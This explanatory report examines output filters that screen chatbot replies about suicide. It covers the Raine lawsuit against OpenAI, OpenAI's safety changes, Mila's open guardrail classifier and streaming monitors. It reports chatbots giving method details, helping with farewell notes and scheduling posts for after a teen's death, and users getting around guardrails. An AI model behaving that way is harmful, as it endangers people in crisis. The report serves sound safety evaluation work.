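They may also describe the 2022 rule too broadly. They call it a ban on any discussion of suicide, but the passage they quote is about users who request inappropriate content. It doesn't clearly require a refusal when a user confides that they feel suicidal.

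The February 2025 rule still prohibited replies that encourage or enable self-harm, and several of the quoted replies appear to breach it. For those replies, the more direct problem was that neither the model's training nor the filter enforced the rule. The Raines respond that the model's instructions contradicted each other, since it is hard to keep a chatbot from reinforcing what the user says if it must never leave the conversation. This argument is stronger for replies that mirrored Adam's despair but gave no instructions for suicide. A filter built to enforce the Model Spec might well have treated those replies as empathy and allowed them.

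### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI answered the complaint on November 25, 2025. It called Adam's death a tragedy and denied that ChatGPT had caused it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI stated that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told the chatbot about risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, that began several years before he first used it.

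OpenAI also argued that Adam had misused the product. According to Gizmodo, the company said that he needed a parent's permission to use ChatGPT and that its rules prohibit using the chatbot for self-harm or bypassing its safety measures. The family's lawyer called the response disturbing and said that OpenAI had failed to address their claims, including that it rushed GPT-4o to market, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*.

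ChatGPT could have made the 100 referrals and also given the harmful replies. The Raines allege that it sometimes added crisis resources to detailed answers about methods. The referrals may matter a lot to whether ChatGPT caused the death, but they are weak evidence of whether the filter worked. A reply that describes a method is still harmful even if it ends with a helpline number, and a filter should block it.

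The argument about bypassing safety measures is also a weak defence of the filter. People in distress may well hide why they are asking, and checking the reply is useful partly because it doesn't depend on the user's honesty.

OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) objected that the original complaint included selected portions of the chats that needed more context. OpenAI gave the court the transcripts under seal. By December 17, the family had decided to keep only some of them sealed, and OpenAI wrote that it would follow the court's decision on what to make public. The transcripts would show who wrote each message, but OpenAI's internal logs would be better evidence of what its classifiers scored and when.

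### Changes since the lawsuit

Most of the changes OpenAI has announced since August 2025 take effect before the model writes its reply, so they are not output filters. They reduce the number of harmful replies that a filter has to catch.

One of these changes is routing, in which ChatGPT hands a conversation to a different model. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published that October, the company reported that it was moving sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. It had also retrained GPT-5, the default model at the time, with advice from more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI reported these results for suicide and self-harm:

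| What OpenAI measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Replies in everyday use that fell short of its standards | An estimated 65% fewer |
| Experts' ratings of replies in difficult conversations (n = 630) | 52% fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o |
| Automated test on more than 1,000 difficult conversations | 91% of replies met the standards, up from 77% for the previous GPT-5 |
| Difficult long conversations | Over 95% reliability |

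In the automated test, the share of replies that fell short dropped from 23% to 9%. OpenAI chose the conversations because they were likely to go wrong, so the failure rate in ordinary use should be much lower. A reply can also fall short without being dangerous, for instance if it is less supportive than OpenAI wants. Across all the mental health topics in the study, the experts agreed with one another about replies only 71% to 77% of the time.

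None of these figures measures the output filter alone, and OpenAI's post gives no separate recall or false alarm rate for it. When a model writes fewer harmful replies, fewer people receive one, but a larger share of the replies the filter blocks are harmless. In the earlier example of a million replies, the filter with a 0.1% false alarm rate had a precision of about 8%. If better training and routing cut the harmful replies from 100 to 35, its precision would fall to about 3%.

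The result for long conversations matters because GPT-4o had done much worse in them. The Raines cite the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI's report on the model's safety tests. GPT-4o handled self-harm instructions correctly 100% of the time in single-prompt tests, but only 73.5% of the time in conversations with several turns. The questions in the two tests may also have differed in difficulty, so length may not explain the whole drop.

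OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes safety summaries, which address risks that carry over from one conversation to another. The summaries are short factual notes about earlier signs of danger, written by a model trained for safety reasoning. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern.

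Suppose a user writes on Monday that they want to die, then opens a new chat on Tuesday and asks how much of a common medicine is safe to take. The question looks routine on its own, but if ChatGPT has a summary of Monday's conversation, it can withhold details it would normally give and ask how the user is.

In OpenAI's tests on suicide and self-harm, the updates increased the rate of safe responses by 50% in long single conversations. Across separate conversations, the increase was 39% with GPT-5.5 Instant, the default model at the time. OpenAI didn't publish the starting rates, so the share of responses that remained unsafe is unclear. A 50% relative improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60%, leaving 40% of responses unsafe, or from 60% to 90%, leaving 10% unsafe.

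OpenAI also had the summaries rated in more than 4,000 evaluations, where they scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score is a concern because a mistaken summary could make ChatGPT needlessly cautious with someone who was never at risk. OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between everyday replies with and without the summaries, but this average could hide a few people whose summaries were wrong.

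The model that writes the reply receives the summaries, but OpenAI's post doesn't mention whether the classifiers that check the reply receive them too. If they don't, they could still let through a dangerous answer to Tuesday's question whenever the model fails to take the summary into account.

### How many users are at risk

OpenAI also estimated in its October 2025 post that about 0.15% of active users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. It estimated that about 0.05% of messages, or one in 2,000, contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent.

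ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). If the share of users showing explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent stayed the same, they numbered more than 1.3 million a week.

OpenAI warns that these estimates may change materially as its methods improve. Because these signs are so rare, some of the conversations it counted may be false alarms, and its detectors will have missed others.

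The Raines cite OpenAI documentation that credits the Moderation API with up to 99.8% accuracy in detecting self-harm content, as a sign of how much the company could have detected. But that figure doesn't show how much self-harm content the API catches. If only 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts, as estimated, a detector that never flagged anything would be about 99.95% accurate.

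Harmful replies are even rarer than messages from people at risk, because most replies to those people are presumably not harmful. An application could limit false alarms by applying a very sensitive threshold, with a false alarm rate of 1%, only to replies to messages that show signs of risk. Out of a million replies, about 500 would get this stricter check, and it would block about five harmless ones. The same threshold applied to every reply would block about 10,000 harmless ones. However, harmful replies to users who show no clear signs of risk would get only the ordinary check.

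### The lawsuits in 2026

In February 2026, a San Francisco judge granted a petition to coordinate 12 wrongful death suits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists the Raine case among them. By December 1, the group had grown to 33 suits before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

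A central question in these cases is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. Under strict product liability, a company can be liable for a defective design even if it took reasonable care. OpenAI argues that this standard doesn't apply because ChatGPT is a service. The families argue that OpenAI's design choices, such as putting emotional intimacy ahead of safety, are product defects.

One of the newer suits concerns a death after OpenAI's October 2025 changes. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026, a few weeks before OpenAI announced its safety summaries. According to his family's lawsuit, he told ChatGPT that he wanted to schedule social media posts to appear after his death, and the chatbot complied. If that is accurate, a filter that read only the reply, without his message, could easily have missed the danger, because instructions for scheduling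 a post contain no encouragement of suicide and no method.

State governments have also sued OpenAI. On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits in their own state courts. Florida had sued in June, so nine state courts are set to consider many of the same claims, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The Canadian province of British Columbia sued in September (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026).

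The eight states mainly allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe when it was harmful, especially to children. Their examples include replies that promoted suicide, assisted with it or failed to discourage it. Some complaints also allege that users can easily get around ChatGPT's guardrails. The states separately accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent.

OpenAI responded that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect. It had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, a set of features with stronger guardrails and parental controls, in August 2026.

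The families' product liability claims depend on whether ChatGPT's design was defective, while the states' main claim depends on whether OpenAI described ChatGPT's safety accurately. A filter that misses some harmful replies doesn't by itself make OpenAI's statements false, because the company has publicly acknowledged that this happens. The states would have a stronger case if internal records showed that the filter missed far more than OpenAI's public statements implied.

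## Mila's small classifier for suicide-related replies

Mila's Suicide Prevention Guardrail is a small classifier that reads a chatbot's replies and flags those that encourage suicide or explain how to do it. Mila, the Montreal research institute, released it in beta on July 9, 2026 with ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), a nonprofit that distributes free safety software. Anyone can download and test it, unlike ChatGPT's filter, which OpenAI keeps private. According to ROOST's *Mila’s Suicide Prevention Guardrail*, the classifier can run on an ordinary computer processor at very low cost. Its Apache 2.0 licence lets companies use and modify it, including in products they sell.

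### From the AI Safety Studio to a beta release

Mila launched its AI Safety Studio in October 2025 with public money from Canada's AI safety institute. The studio's first project was to prevent suicides linked to chatbots. Mila (2025) aimed to launch guardrails within a year that would detect dangerous conversations, prevent harmful replies and direct users to public health services. The beta, released nine months later, only detects harmful replies, and the developer has to build the rest.

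In March 2026, Mila held a week-long hackathon with Kids Help Phone, a Canadian crisis service for young people, and two companies, Bell and Buzz HPC. Mila's *Building Safer AI for Youth Mental Health* reports 333 participants in 80 teams. The teams worked on safeguards for a chatbot that Kids Help Phone is developing separately from the guardrail, but the hackathon also helped identify the guardrail's weaknesses. ROOST credits the hackathon, clinicians and other specialists with raising the need for the guardrail to work on real replies, take account of context and suggest safer answers.

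Mila and ROOST announced their partnership that June, around the time of a meeting of G7 digital ministers in Paris. ROOST's *Strengthening the Global Safety Commons* (2026) argues that general-purpose filters miss the psychological signals that matter in young people's conversations with chatbots, and that smaller companies have few open tools for detecting them.

ROOST describes the guardrail as targeting only encouragement and instructions, while Mila (2026) also includes replies that "fail to handle youth mental health risk with appropriate care". A filter that sees just the reply can catch only a few of these, such as a reply that mocks someone for feeling suicidal. The same limit applies to KORA's wider definition of harm.

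### How a BERT classifier scores a reply

The guardrail is a version of BERT, a type of language model that Google introduced in 2018. Unlike a chatbot, which predicts each word from the words before it, BERT uses the words on both sides, which suits it to judging a finished text. Google trained the original by having it guess hidden words in books and Wikipedia articles, so it had learned much about how words relate before anyone trained it for a particular task.

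In the standard design, a program first splits the reply into tokens, which are common words or pieces of rarer ones ("hopelessness" might become "hopeless" and "ness"), and adds a special marker at the start. The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a series of layers, each of which updates every vector based on the others. In "I would never want you to die", for example, the vector for "die" takes in information from "never".

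After the last layer, the vector for the marker at the start represents the whole reply. This vector, *h*, has 768 numbers in the smaller of Google's two original models. The classifier converts it to a score:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here *w* contains one weight for each number in *h*, and *b* is a constant. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1.

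Suppose *h* had only three numbers, (0.9, −0.2, 1.5), with weights of (1.2, 0.5, 0.8) and a constant of −1. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results gives 2.18, and the constant reduces this to 1.18. The score is σ(1.18), or about 0.76. An application would flag this reply at a threshold of 0.5 but release it at 0.8.

The weights come from fine-tuning, in which developers continue training the model on labelled examples. If *y* is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 for a harmless one, the usual measure of error is

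$$L = -\left[\,y \ln p + (1-y)\ln(1-p)\,\right]$$

A score of 0.76 gives an error of about 0.27 if the reply is harmful and 1.4 if it is harmless. Training adjusts *w*, *b* and BERT's own parameters to reduce the average error. The labels come without reasons, so the classifier will use any pattern that separates the two groups, including patterns unrelated to harm.

Models of this kind also have a length limit. Google's original BERT accepts 512 tokens, very roughly 400 English words, and NeuralTrust's *prompt-guard-oss-small*, a small classifier for a different task, cuts its input at the same point. Many chatbot replies are longer. In the pesticide example from Lenin and colleagues, the dangerous directions came several paragraphs into the answer, possibly past this limit. A developer can avoid the problem by splitting a long reply into overlapping parts, scoring each one, and using the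 highest score.

ROOST lets developers set their own balance between misses and false alarms, but this only helps if the scores are reasonably spread out. *Guardrail Design for the Kids Help Phone Virtual Assistant*, by Lee, Chassé and colleagues, reports that one of their classifiers at the hackathon labelled every conversation low-risk at a threshold of 0.50 and every conversation high-risk at 0.35. That classifier read conversations, not single replies, and Mila's may behave much better. Still, a developer should plot the scores for a sample of real replies before relying on this setting.

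### Training on synthetic replies

Harmful replies are rare, and most occur in private conversations. Simona Gandrabur, who leads the AI Safety Studio, told BetaKit that the biggest challenge was finding real-world data on how conversations drift toward psychosis (*Mila researchers target “AI psychosis” amid concerns about chatbots’ mental health impact*). Data on replies about suicide are presumably just as hard to get.

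Mila therefore trained the guardrail on synthetic examples, which a language model wrote from prompts based on written principles. ROOST has published these prompts so that other developers can reproduce the data or add to it.

An invented principle shows how the method works: "A reply that presents suicide as a reasonable choice is harmful, even if its tone is kind." A developer could ask a language model for many replies that break this principle and for harmless replies with similar wording. One pair might be:

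- Harmful: "You've thought about this for a long time, and I respect your decision to go."
- Harmless: "You've thought about this for a long time, and I'm glad you told me."

The labels come from the principle, so nobody has to label each reply by hand. The shared opening also matters, because if only the harmful examples contained "You've thought about this for a long time", the classifier could learn to flag that phrase, which a supportive reply might well contain.

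Developers can use the method on a large scale. *HaloGuard 1.0-4B*, the documentation for a guard model that checks prompts, describes 46 written policies with 2,940 subcategories. The model's developers used them to generate about 1.26 million training records, roughly 430 per subcategory, including harmless counterparts to harmful examples.

A language model wrote the synthetic data, so they should be closer in style to a chatbot's replies than the Reddit posts that IBM used. This is an advantage for a reply filter, since it should reduce the loss of recall that Zhang and Ren measured on paraphrased posts.

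The labels can be wrong, however, because a model asked for a harmful reply may refuse or write something too mild to fit the label. Lompo (2026) used several methods to catch such errors while working on a filter for young people's messages in English and French. A second language model checked whether each conversation contained the intended warning sign. For the hardest examples, it also rated how realistic and subtle the conversation was and sent weak attempts back with comments. Lompo then removed leftover phrases such as "Sure, here is a conversation" and had the affected examples labelled again.

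Removing these phrases prevents a classifier from relying on them to identify harmful text. If they appeared mostly in harmful examples, it could do very well in training by detecting them, then fail on real text that doesn't contain them. Differences in length, punctuation or politeness between harmful and harmless examples can cause the same problem and are harder to notice.

Lompo also created borderline cases by having a model soften the warning signs in some conversations. Examples like these would be particularly useful for a reply filter, because a chatbot with good safety training rarely writes anything blunt.

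### The test results

ROOST reports two results for Mila's guardrail. The first is an F1 score of 0.99 on 1,200 synthetic examples that Mila had kept out of the training data. F1 combines precision and recall, and in counts of replies it equals

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

*TP* is the number of harmful replies caught, *FP* the number of false alarms and *FN* the number of misses.

If half of the examples were harmful, for instance, six misses and six false alarms would give this score. Six false alarms among 600 harmless examples is a rate of 1%, which is far too high for blocking replies when harm is rare. Even if the filter raised no false alarms on 600 harmless examples, its true false alarm rate could be as high as about 0.5%. The test is therefore too small to show whether the filter is accurate enough to block replies in a large product.

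The bigger problem is that the test examples came from the same process as the training data. The two sets probably use similar phrasing and portray harmful replies in the same way, so a classifier that had learned the generator's style would also score well. ROOST's list of remaining work includes making the data effective on real replies.

Lee and colleagues' system reached an F1 of 0.906, but only 0.720 on a separate set of conversations that differed from its training data. The figures for that set correspond to the system catching 36 of 42 high-risk conversations and wrongly flagging 22 of 52 low-risk ones. The exact size of the drop is uncertain because the team claims elsewhere in their report to have caught all 42.

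Lompo's filter did better on 94 real conversations, apparently the same set, since 42 of them were also high-risk. It caught 37 of those 42 and raised eight false alarms, for an F1 of 0.851. Lompo reviewed the five misses and judged them all borderline. Training on synthetic data can produce a useful filter for real conversations, although Lompo started from a seven-billion-parameter model, which is much larger than BERT. Both filters detect distress in what a young person writes, while Mila's guardrail is meant to detect harmful replies, so its results could be better or worse.

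Mila's guardrail also had a recall of about 0.89 on a smaller set of indirect and coded cases. It would catch about 89 of every 100 harmful replies like these and let about 11 through. This result is more informative than the first because people wrote these cases to be difficult.

The recall estimate is still uncertain. If the set contained 100 harmful replies, the true recall could plausibly be between 81% and 94%, and with fewer replies the range would be wider. Recall also means little without a false alarm rate, which ROOST's announcement doesn't give for the handmade set.

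The same gap weakens ROOST's claim that the guardrail consistently has higher recall than general-purpose filters on suicide assistance. ROOST leaves the details to the model card, the technical document that accompanies the release. Mila designed the guardrail for high recall, so a fair comparison would require setting every filter to the same false alarm rate.

University Affairs reports that Mila plans to review the filter's performance in use after one year, focusing on the number of cases in which distress was correctly detected and filtered, and on the rate of false positives. The number of correct detections will rise with the number of users, and it doesn't include the cases the filter missed. To estimate recall, reviewers would also have to label replies that the filter released. If one reply in 10,000 is harmful, a random sample of 10,000 would contain only about one harmful reply,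 so reviewers would do better to focus on replies that scored just below the threshold and on conversations in which the user seemed to be at risk.

### The case for a narrow filter

Mila's guardrail is small because it screens only for suicide-related content. In *Welcoming Mistral's Shieldstral to the ROOST Model Community*, Ponak explains that the cost of each check depends on the size of the model and how much text it generates. A BERT classifier processes the whole reply at once and produces a score, while a reasoning guard model must first write an explanation, one token at a time.

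In Lee and colleagues' tests, two small classifiers took about eight milliseconds per check, while a language model acting as judge took more than three seconds, or about half a second after the team rewrote the judge's instructions. But the two classifiers flagged nearly every conversation, so their speed was of little use.

Low cost can let a company check every reply instead of only a sample. A small company or a charity could run Mila's guardrail on a server it already has, without sending private conversations about suicide to an outside service. Because the weights are open, it could also retrain the model on its own false alarms, as Zhang and Ren did with IBM's detector.

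A narrow filter ignores every other kind of harm, so a developer will usually need to combine it with others, which ROOST calls stacking. If an application blocks a reply when either of two filters flags it, each filter can catch replies the other misses. Suppose Mila's guardrail catches 89 of 100 indirect replies and a second filter catches 60. The pair would miss about four if their errors were unrelated, and 11 if the second filter caught only replies that the guardrail also caught. The real figure is probably between these, since both filters are likely to do worse on the subtlest replies. The pair would also raise more false alarms than either filter alone.

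Filters can also work in sequence. In an article on safety models from the games company Roblox, ROOST suggests pairing fast or specialised models, including Mila's, with a reasoning model such as gpt-oss-safeguard. OpenAI, which developed that model, recommends it for nuanced subjects where speed matters less. If a fast filter flagged 10,000 of a million replies, the slower model would check only 1% of the traffic. If the slower model then cleared 95% of the false alarms, the application would block about 500 harmless replies instead of 10,000. The fast filter needs a low threshold because any harmful reply it misses never reaches the slower model.

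Shieldstral, a guard model that the French company Mistral released in August 2026, is an alternative to a narrow classifier. Like Llama Guard, it takes the policy as part of its input. The policy is a yes-or-no question, such as whether a text encourages suicide, and Shieldstral returns the probability of a yes. Mila's guardrail, by contrast, would usually need new training examples if the policy changed. Shieldstral can also judge a user's message and the reply together. It has three billion parameters, compared with about 110 million for the smaller of the original BERT models, so checking every reply in a busy product would normally require a graphics card. Ponak reports that Shieldstral follows detailed policies better than short ones, so the developer still has to define harmful replies carefully.

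### When a harmless reply is dangerous

Mila's guardrail checks each reply without the conversation that led to it. For example, a user might tell a chatbot on Friday evening that this will be their last weekend alive, then a few messages later ask for a note to a neighbour about their dog. The guardrail would check only the chatbot's reply: "Hi Sam, could you take Biscuit from Sunday? His food is in the hall cupboard, and he likes a walk before breakfast."

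The note neither encourages suicide nor describes a method, so the guardrail would probably score it close to 0. It would be the right reply to someone leaving on holiday, but it helps this user prepare for suicide and does not address what they have just disclosed.

No threshold can separate harmful from harmless uses of the same note, because the same text always receives the same score. More training data wouldn't help either. If the note appeared in 1,000 conversations and two of the users had announced a plan to die, the training data would contain the same words labelled harmful twice and harmless 998 times. The score that minimises the error would then be 0.002. A threshold low enough to catch the two dangerous notes would also block the other 998 and many unrelated replies.

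A developer could try pasting the user's message in front of the reply, but the guardrail was trained only on replies, so it might flag the user's own words about dying and block a supportive answer. A filter has to be trained on whole exchanges to use them well. The health company Sword Health has trained a filter that reads earlier turns.

Replies like the note to the neighbour may be a growing part of the problem. *AI safety gaps* (Fried and Mills, 2026) reports on a study by Transluce, a nonprofit that simulated more than 50,000 conversations between chatbots and users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. Leading models were less likely than earlier ones to encourage suicide explicitly, but most were still too willing to help with farewell notes and other tasks when the user's distress was apparent. Some farewell notes would be recognisable from their wording, but many of the other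 replies would look ordinary without the conversation. If this trend continues, explicit encouragement, which Mila's guardrail should detect best, will make up a shrinking share of harmful replies.

The guardrail should be more useful against instructions, because a description of a method is usually recognisable whatever the user wrote before. It may also be more useful with older or smaller chatbots that have had little safety training and still write blunt replies. The developers of such chatbots often can't afford a larger filter.

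### Languages and replacement replies

Language coverage is another limit of the beta. ROOST plans multilingual versions and says the training method transfers easily to other languages, since a developer can generate new examples from the same principles. Translation alone may not be enough, because young people in Quebec often mix French and English, and an indirect phrase in one language may have no close equivalent in the other. For the hackathon, Lee and colleagues generated 20% of their conversations in Quebec French and 15% in a mixture of French and English.

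They also found that a reply's main fault can be that it is in the wrong language. Across 10,199 simulated conversations with Kids Help Phone's assistant, they counted 1,128 failures, and in about 64% of these the assistant answered French or mixed-language messages only in English. A kind reply in the wrong language contains nothing for a reply filter to flag, but it may be of little use to a teenager in crisis.

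When the guardrail flags a reply, it doesn't write a replacement. Mila and ROOST hope that later versions will propose safe alternatives. For now, the developer has to prepare a fallback message or have the chatbot try again, and decide when to involve a person. Mila warns that the guardrail doesn't replace crisis support, professional care or human review. If a developer installs it without preparing a fallback, someone who has just disclosed a suicide plan could get no answer when a harmful reply is blocked.

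## Filtering a reply while it is being written

Mila's guardrail scores a finished reply, but most chatbots stream their replies, showing the text while the model is still writing it. Streaming lets the user start reading immediately. A filter that needs the whole reply removes this advantage if the application holds back the text until the check is complete. If the application shows the text anyway, the user may read something harmful before the filter flags it and the application withdraws it.

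A developer can also check the reply in chunks or token by token as the model generates it. Both methods shorten the user's wait, but the filter has to classify an unfinished reply.

### Delay and exposure

Suppose a chatbot writes 60 tokens a second, a reply has 600 tokens (about 450 English words), and each check takes 0.2 seconds. The model needs ten seconds to write the reply, so if the application checks the full reply before showing any of it, the user sees nothing for 10.2 seconds.

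If the application checks after every 50 tokens, the first chunk is complete at 0.83 seconds and the filter returns its verdict at 1.03 seconds. An application that shows text immediately will display another 12 tokens during the check, so up to 62 tokens of harmful text, or about 45 words, can be on screen when the filter stops the reply. If the application instead holds each chunk until the filter has checked it, the user waits about a second for the first text but never sees a flagged chunk. Later chunks arrive without extra delay because the model writes the next chunk while the filter checks the last one.

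| Design | First text appears after | Harmful text on screen at the stop | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the full reply | 10.2 seconds | None | 1 |
| Show at once, check at the end | Almost no time | Up to 600 tokens | 1 |
| Show at once, check every 50 tokens | Almost no time | Up to 62 tokens | 12 |
| Hold each chunk of 50 tokens | 1.03 seconds | None from the flagged chunk | 12 |
| Judge every token | Almost no time | Often a few tokens | 600 |

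These figures assume that the filter detects the harm in the first chunk that contains it. If it needs three chunks to detect the harm, the user will already have received the first two, even in the design that holds each chunk for checking.

Users also read less than appears on screen, because most adults read about four words a second and this chatbot writes about 45. If the application removes flagged text quickly, the user may read only a few words of it. But people skim, and someone looking for a method may go straight to a list or take a screenshot. If the application stops the reply but leaves the text in place, the user can read all of it.

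### Checking in chunks

Smaller chunks shorten the first wait, but only if the filter can keep up. If a chunk has *c* tokens, the model writes *v* tokens a second and a check takes *D* seconds, each chunk after the first adds a delay of

$$\Delta = \max\left(0,\; D - \frac{c}{v}\right)$$

With 50 tokens per chunk, the model takes 0.83 seconds to write each chunk, so a check of 0.2 seconds adds no delay. With ten tokens per chunk, it takes 0.17 seconds, so each check adds about 0.03 seconds. Over the 60 chunks of the example reply, the delay grows to about two seconds.

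A faster filter avoids the problem. In *SentGuard*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a guard model that checks a reply at each punctuation mark and takes 36 milliseconds per check. They estimated the delays by replaying replies that averaged 160 tokens in 16 chunks. Pausing the chatbot for every check added 576 milliseconds. Running each check while the chatbot wrote the next chunk added 36 milliseconds when the chatbot wrote at up to 160 tokens a second, because only the final check caused a wait.

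A single check at the end also added 36 milliseconds, but that comparison excludes the wait for the first text. At 60 tokens a second, a user would wait about 2.7 seconds for a full 160-token reply and about 0.2 seconds for SentGuard's first chunk.

Checking in chunks also repeats work, because an ordinary guard model has to reread the whole reply so far to judge each new chunk in context. For the 600-token reply, the 12 checks cover 50 tokens, then 100, then 150 and so on, for a total of 3,900. A filter designed for streaming keeps its internal results from earlier tokens, so it processes each token only once.

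### More checks, more false alarms

Each extra check gives the filter another chance to stop a harmless reply by mistake. If a filter wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless text at each check, and its errors were independent, it would stop 1.2% of harmless replies after 12 checks and 45% after 600. Real errors are far from independent because each check covers nearly the same text as the one before, but the false alarm rate for whole replies can still rise sharply.

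In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) tested a classifier that they had trained on complete replies. It wrongly flagged 6.7% of harmless replies when run on the full text. When run after every token, it stopped 36.8% of them, even though a stop required ten separate flags. An unfinished reply can look quite different from the complete ones used in training. For example, a sentence that describes a dangerous belief may come just before the sentence that rejects it.

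Training on unfinished text reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. SentGuard, which was trained on partial replies, detected 90.5% of harmful replies within the first two chunks, on average across five test sets. It also stopped 7.4% of harmless replies. Yu and colleagues call the chunks sentences, but their program also splits text at commas, and a chunk averages only about ten tokens. SentGuard therefore often flags a harmful reply before the end of its first full sentence.

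### The Streaming Content Monitor

Li and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, built the Streaming Content Monitor to judge every new token in a reply. To train it, they created FineHarm, a dataset of about 29,000 prompts and replies with a label for each token to show where in a reply the harm lies. About 12,800 of the replies are harmful.

Many of the replies in FineHarm came from an existing safety dataset. To get more harmful ones, the researchers generated replies with a language model that had no safety training and labelled them by majority vote among three classifiers, including OpenAI's moderation service and Llama Guard. Some of the labels may therefore repeat those classifiers' mistakes.

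To label the tokens, the team first had a language model split each reply into sentences and mark each sentence as harmful or harmless. They discarded replies whose sentence labels contradicted the label for the whole reply. In each harmful sentence, a program then labelled the words that carry most of the meaning, such as nouns, verbs and adjectives, as harmful and the rest as harmless.

This rule is crude because it would label "sounds", "right" and "choice" as harmful in "It sounds like the right choice for you", said to someone who plans to die. But "right" and "choice" are harmless in "Calling your sister was the right choice". The monitor can distinguish these uses only from context, which it gets from the user's prompt and the reply so far.

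#### How the monitor learns

The monitor starts from a Qwen2.5 language model, which turns each token and the text before it into a vector. A token scorer estimates from this vector whether the token is harmful. During training, a second scorer uses the vector of the last token to judge the reply as a whole. The training objective combines three measures of error:

$$L = \alpha L_{\text{tok}} + (1-\alpha) L_{\text{hol}} + \beta L_{\text{logic}}$$

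The first term measures errors on individual tokens and the second measures errors on whole replies. The weights α and β set the balance. The third term links the two scorers through a rule that a harmful reply must contain at least one harmful token:

$$L_{\text{logic}} = -\ln\left(1 - c_{\text{hol}} + c_{\text{hol}}\,c_{\text{tok}}\right)$$

Here $c_{\text{hol}}$ is the score for the whole reply and $c_{\text{tok}}$ is the highest score of any token in it. If the whole reply scores 0.9 but the highest token score is 0.2, the expression in brackets is 0.28 and the error is about 1.27. If the highest token score is 0.95 instead, the error falls to about 0.05. Training therefore pushes the monitor to identify the words that make a reply harmful.

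The rule works in only one direction. If the whole reply scores 0.1 and one token scores 0.95, the error is just 0.005, so this term does almost nothing to prevent false alarms. Consistent with this, adding the term to the largest version of the monitor raised recall from 92.4% to 97.2% but also raised the false alarm rate from 0.7% to 2.3%.

After training, the developer removes the scorer for whole replies and runs only the token scorer. The monitor stops a reply once *k* tokens have scored above a threshold. In the main tests, *k* was four. Raising *k* from 1 to 10 increased precision from about 84% to 98% and reduced recall from about 99% to 91%. Li and colleagues suggest a low *k* for children's services, where a miss matters more. In a chatbot that teenagers use for emotional support, a low *k* would also interrupt harmless replies more often.

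#### Accuracy and speed

The most accurate version caught 98.0% of the harmful replies in the test set and stopped 2.1% of the harmless ones. A classifier of the same size that read each reply in full did about as well. Nearly half of the test replies were harmful, however. In the earlier example, where only 100 of a million replies are harmful, the monitor would catch about 98 of them and interrupt about 21,000 harmless replies.

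On average, the monitor needed only the first 18% of a harmful reply. It stopped about half of them within the first 10% of their length and more than 80% within the first 30%. FineHarm's harmful replies average just over 400 words, so 18% is roughly 75 words. That text may be a harmless introduction, but it is long enough to encourage someone to die or to give the main steps of a method. An application that shows text as it is generated would already have displayed it.

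The early stops may also depend heavily on the prompts. In FineHarm, 99% of the harmful replies answer a harmful prompt, compared with 37% of the harmless ones. The monitor reads the prompt, so it has a strong clue before the reply begins. In conversations about suicide, however, a message that sounds alarming usually calls for a reply, and most of those replies are presumably supportive. A monitor that had learned to flag any reply to an alarming prompt would interrupt many supportive replies.

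### Qwen3Guard's streaming version

Alibaba's Qwen team released a guard model in two versions, one that checks finished text and a streaming version that checks a reply as it is being written (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025, *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*). They trained the streaming version to find the point at which a reply becomes harmful. They call a reply "controversial" if its harm depends on context, and developers can choose to treat such replies as safe or unsafe.

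People often disagree about the token at which harm begins, so the team produced the labels automatically. For each point in a harmful reply, several language models wrote possible endings, and the version of Qwen3Guard for finished text classified the completed replies. If it classified at least 85% of them as unsafe or controversial, a larger Qwen model then judged the text up to that point, without guessing what would follow. The team gave the reply's harmful label to the first token at which both tests indicated harm and to all later tokens, and labeled the earlier ones safe.

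Language models can produce harmful endings from an innocent start, so without the second test the filter might learn to flag text that contains nothing wrong. In use, the filter also counts a reply as harmful only after flagging two tokens in a row, so a single stray score can't stop a reply.

To test the filter's timing, annotators marked the first harmful sentence in each of 813 replies. In nearly 86% of them, the filter's first flag fell within that sentence. One of the team's examples concerns a suicide method. Its first sentence gives general safety information, its second, which the annotators marked, turns to instructions, and its last returns to safety advice. If an application held each sentence until the filter had checked it, it could show the first sentence and withhold the rest.

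The streaming version scored on average about two points lower than the version for finished text. Zhao and colleagues warn that the streaming version may be less reliable when an early phrase is ambiguous or depends on context, which is common in replies to people in distress.

### StreamGuard and the prediction of harm

StreamGuard, from the Japanese company SB Intuitions, predicts whether an unfinished reply will become harmful, so it can stop the reply before the chatbot has written anything harmful. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues trained it on examples from four public safety datasets (*Predict, Don't React*, 2026).

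#### How the training targets are made

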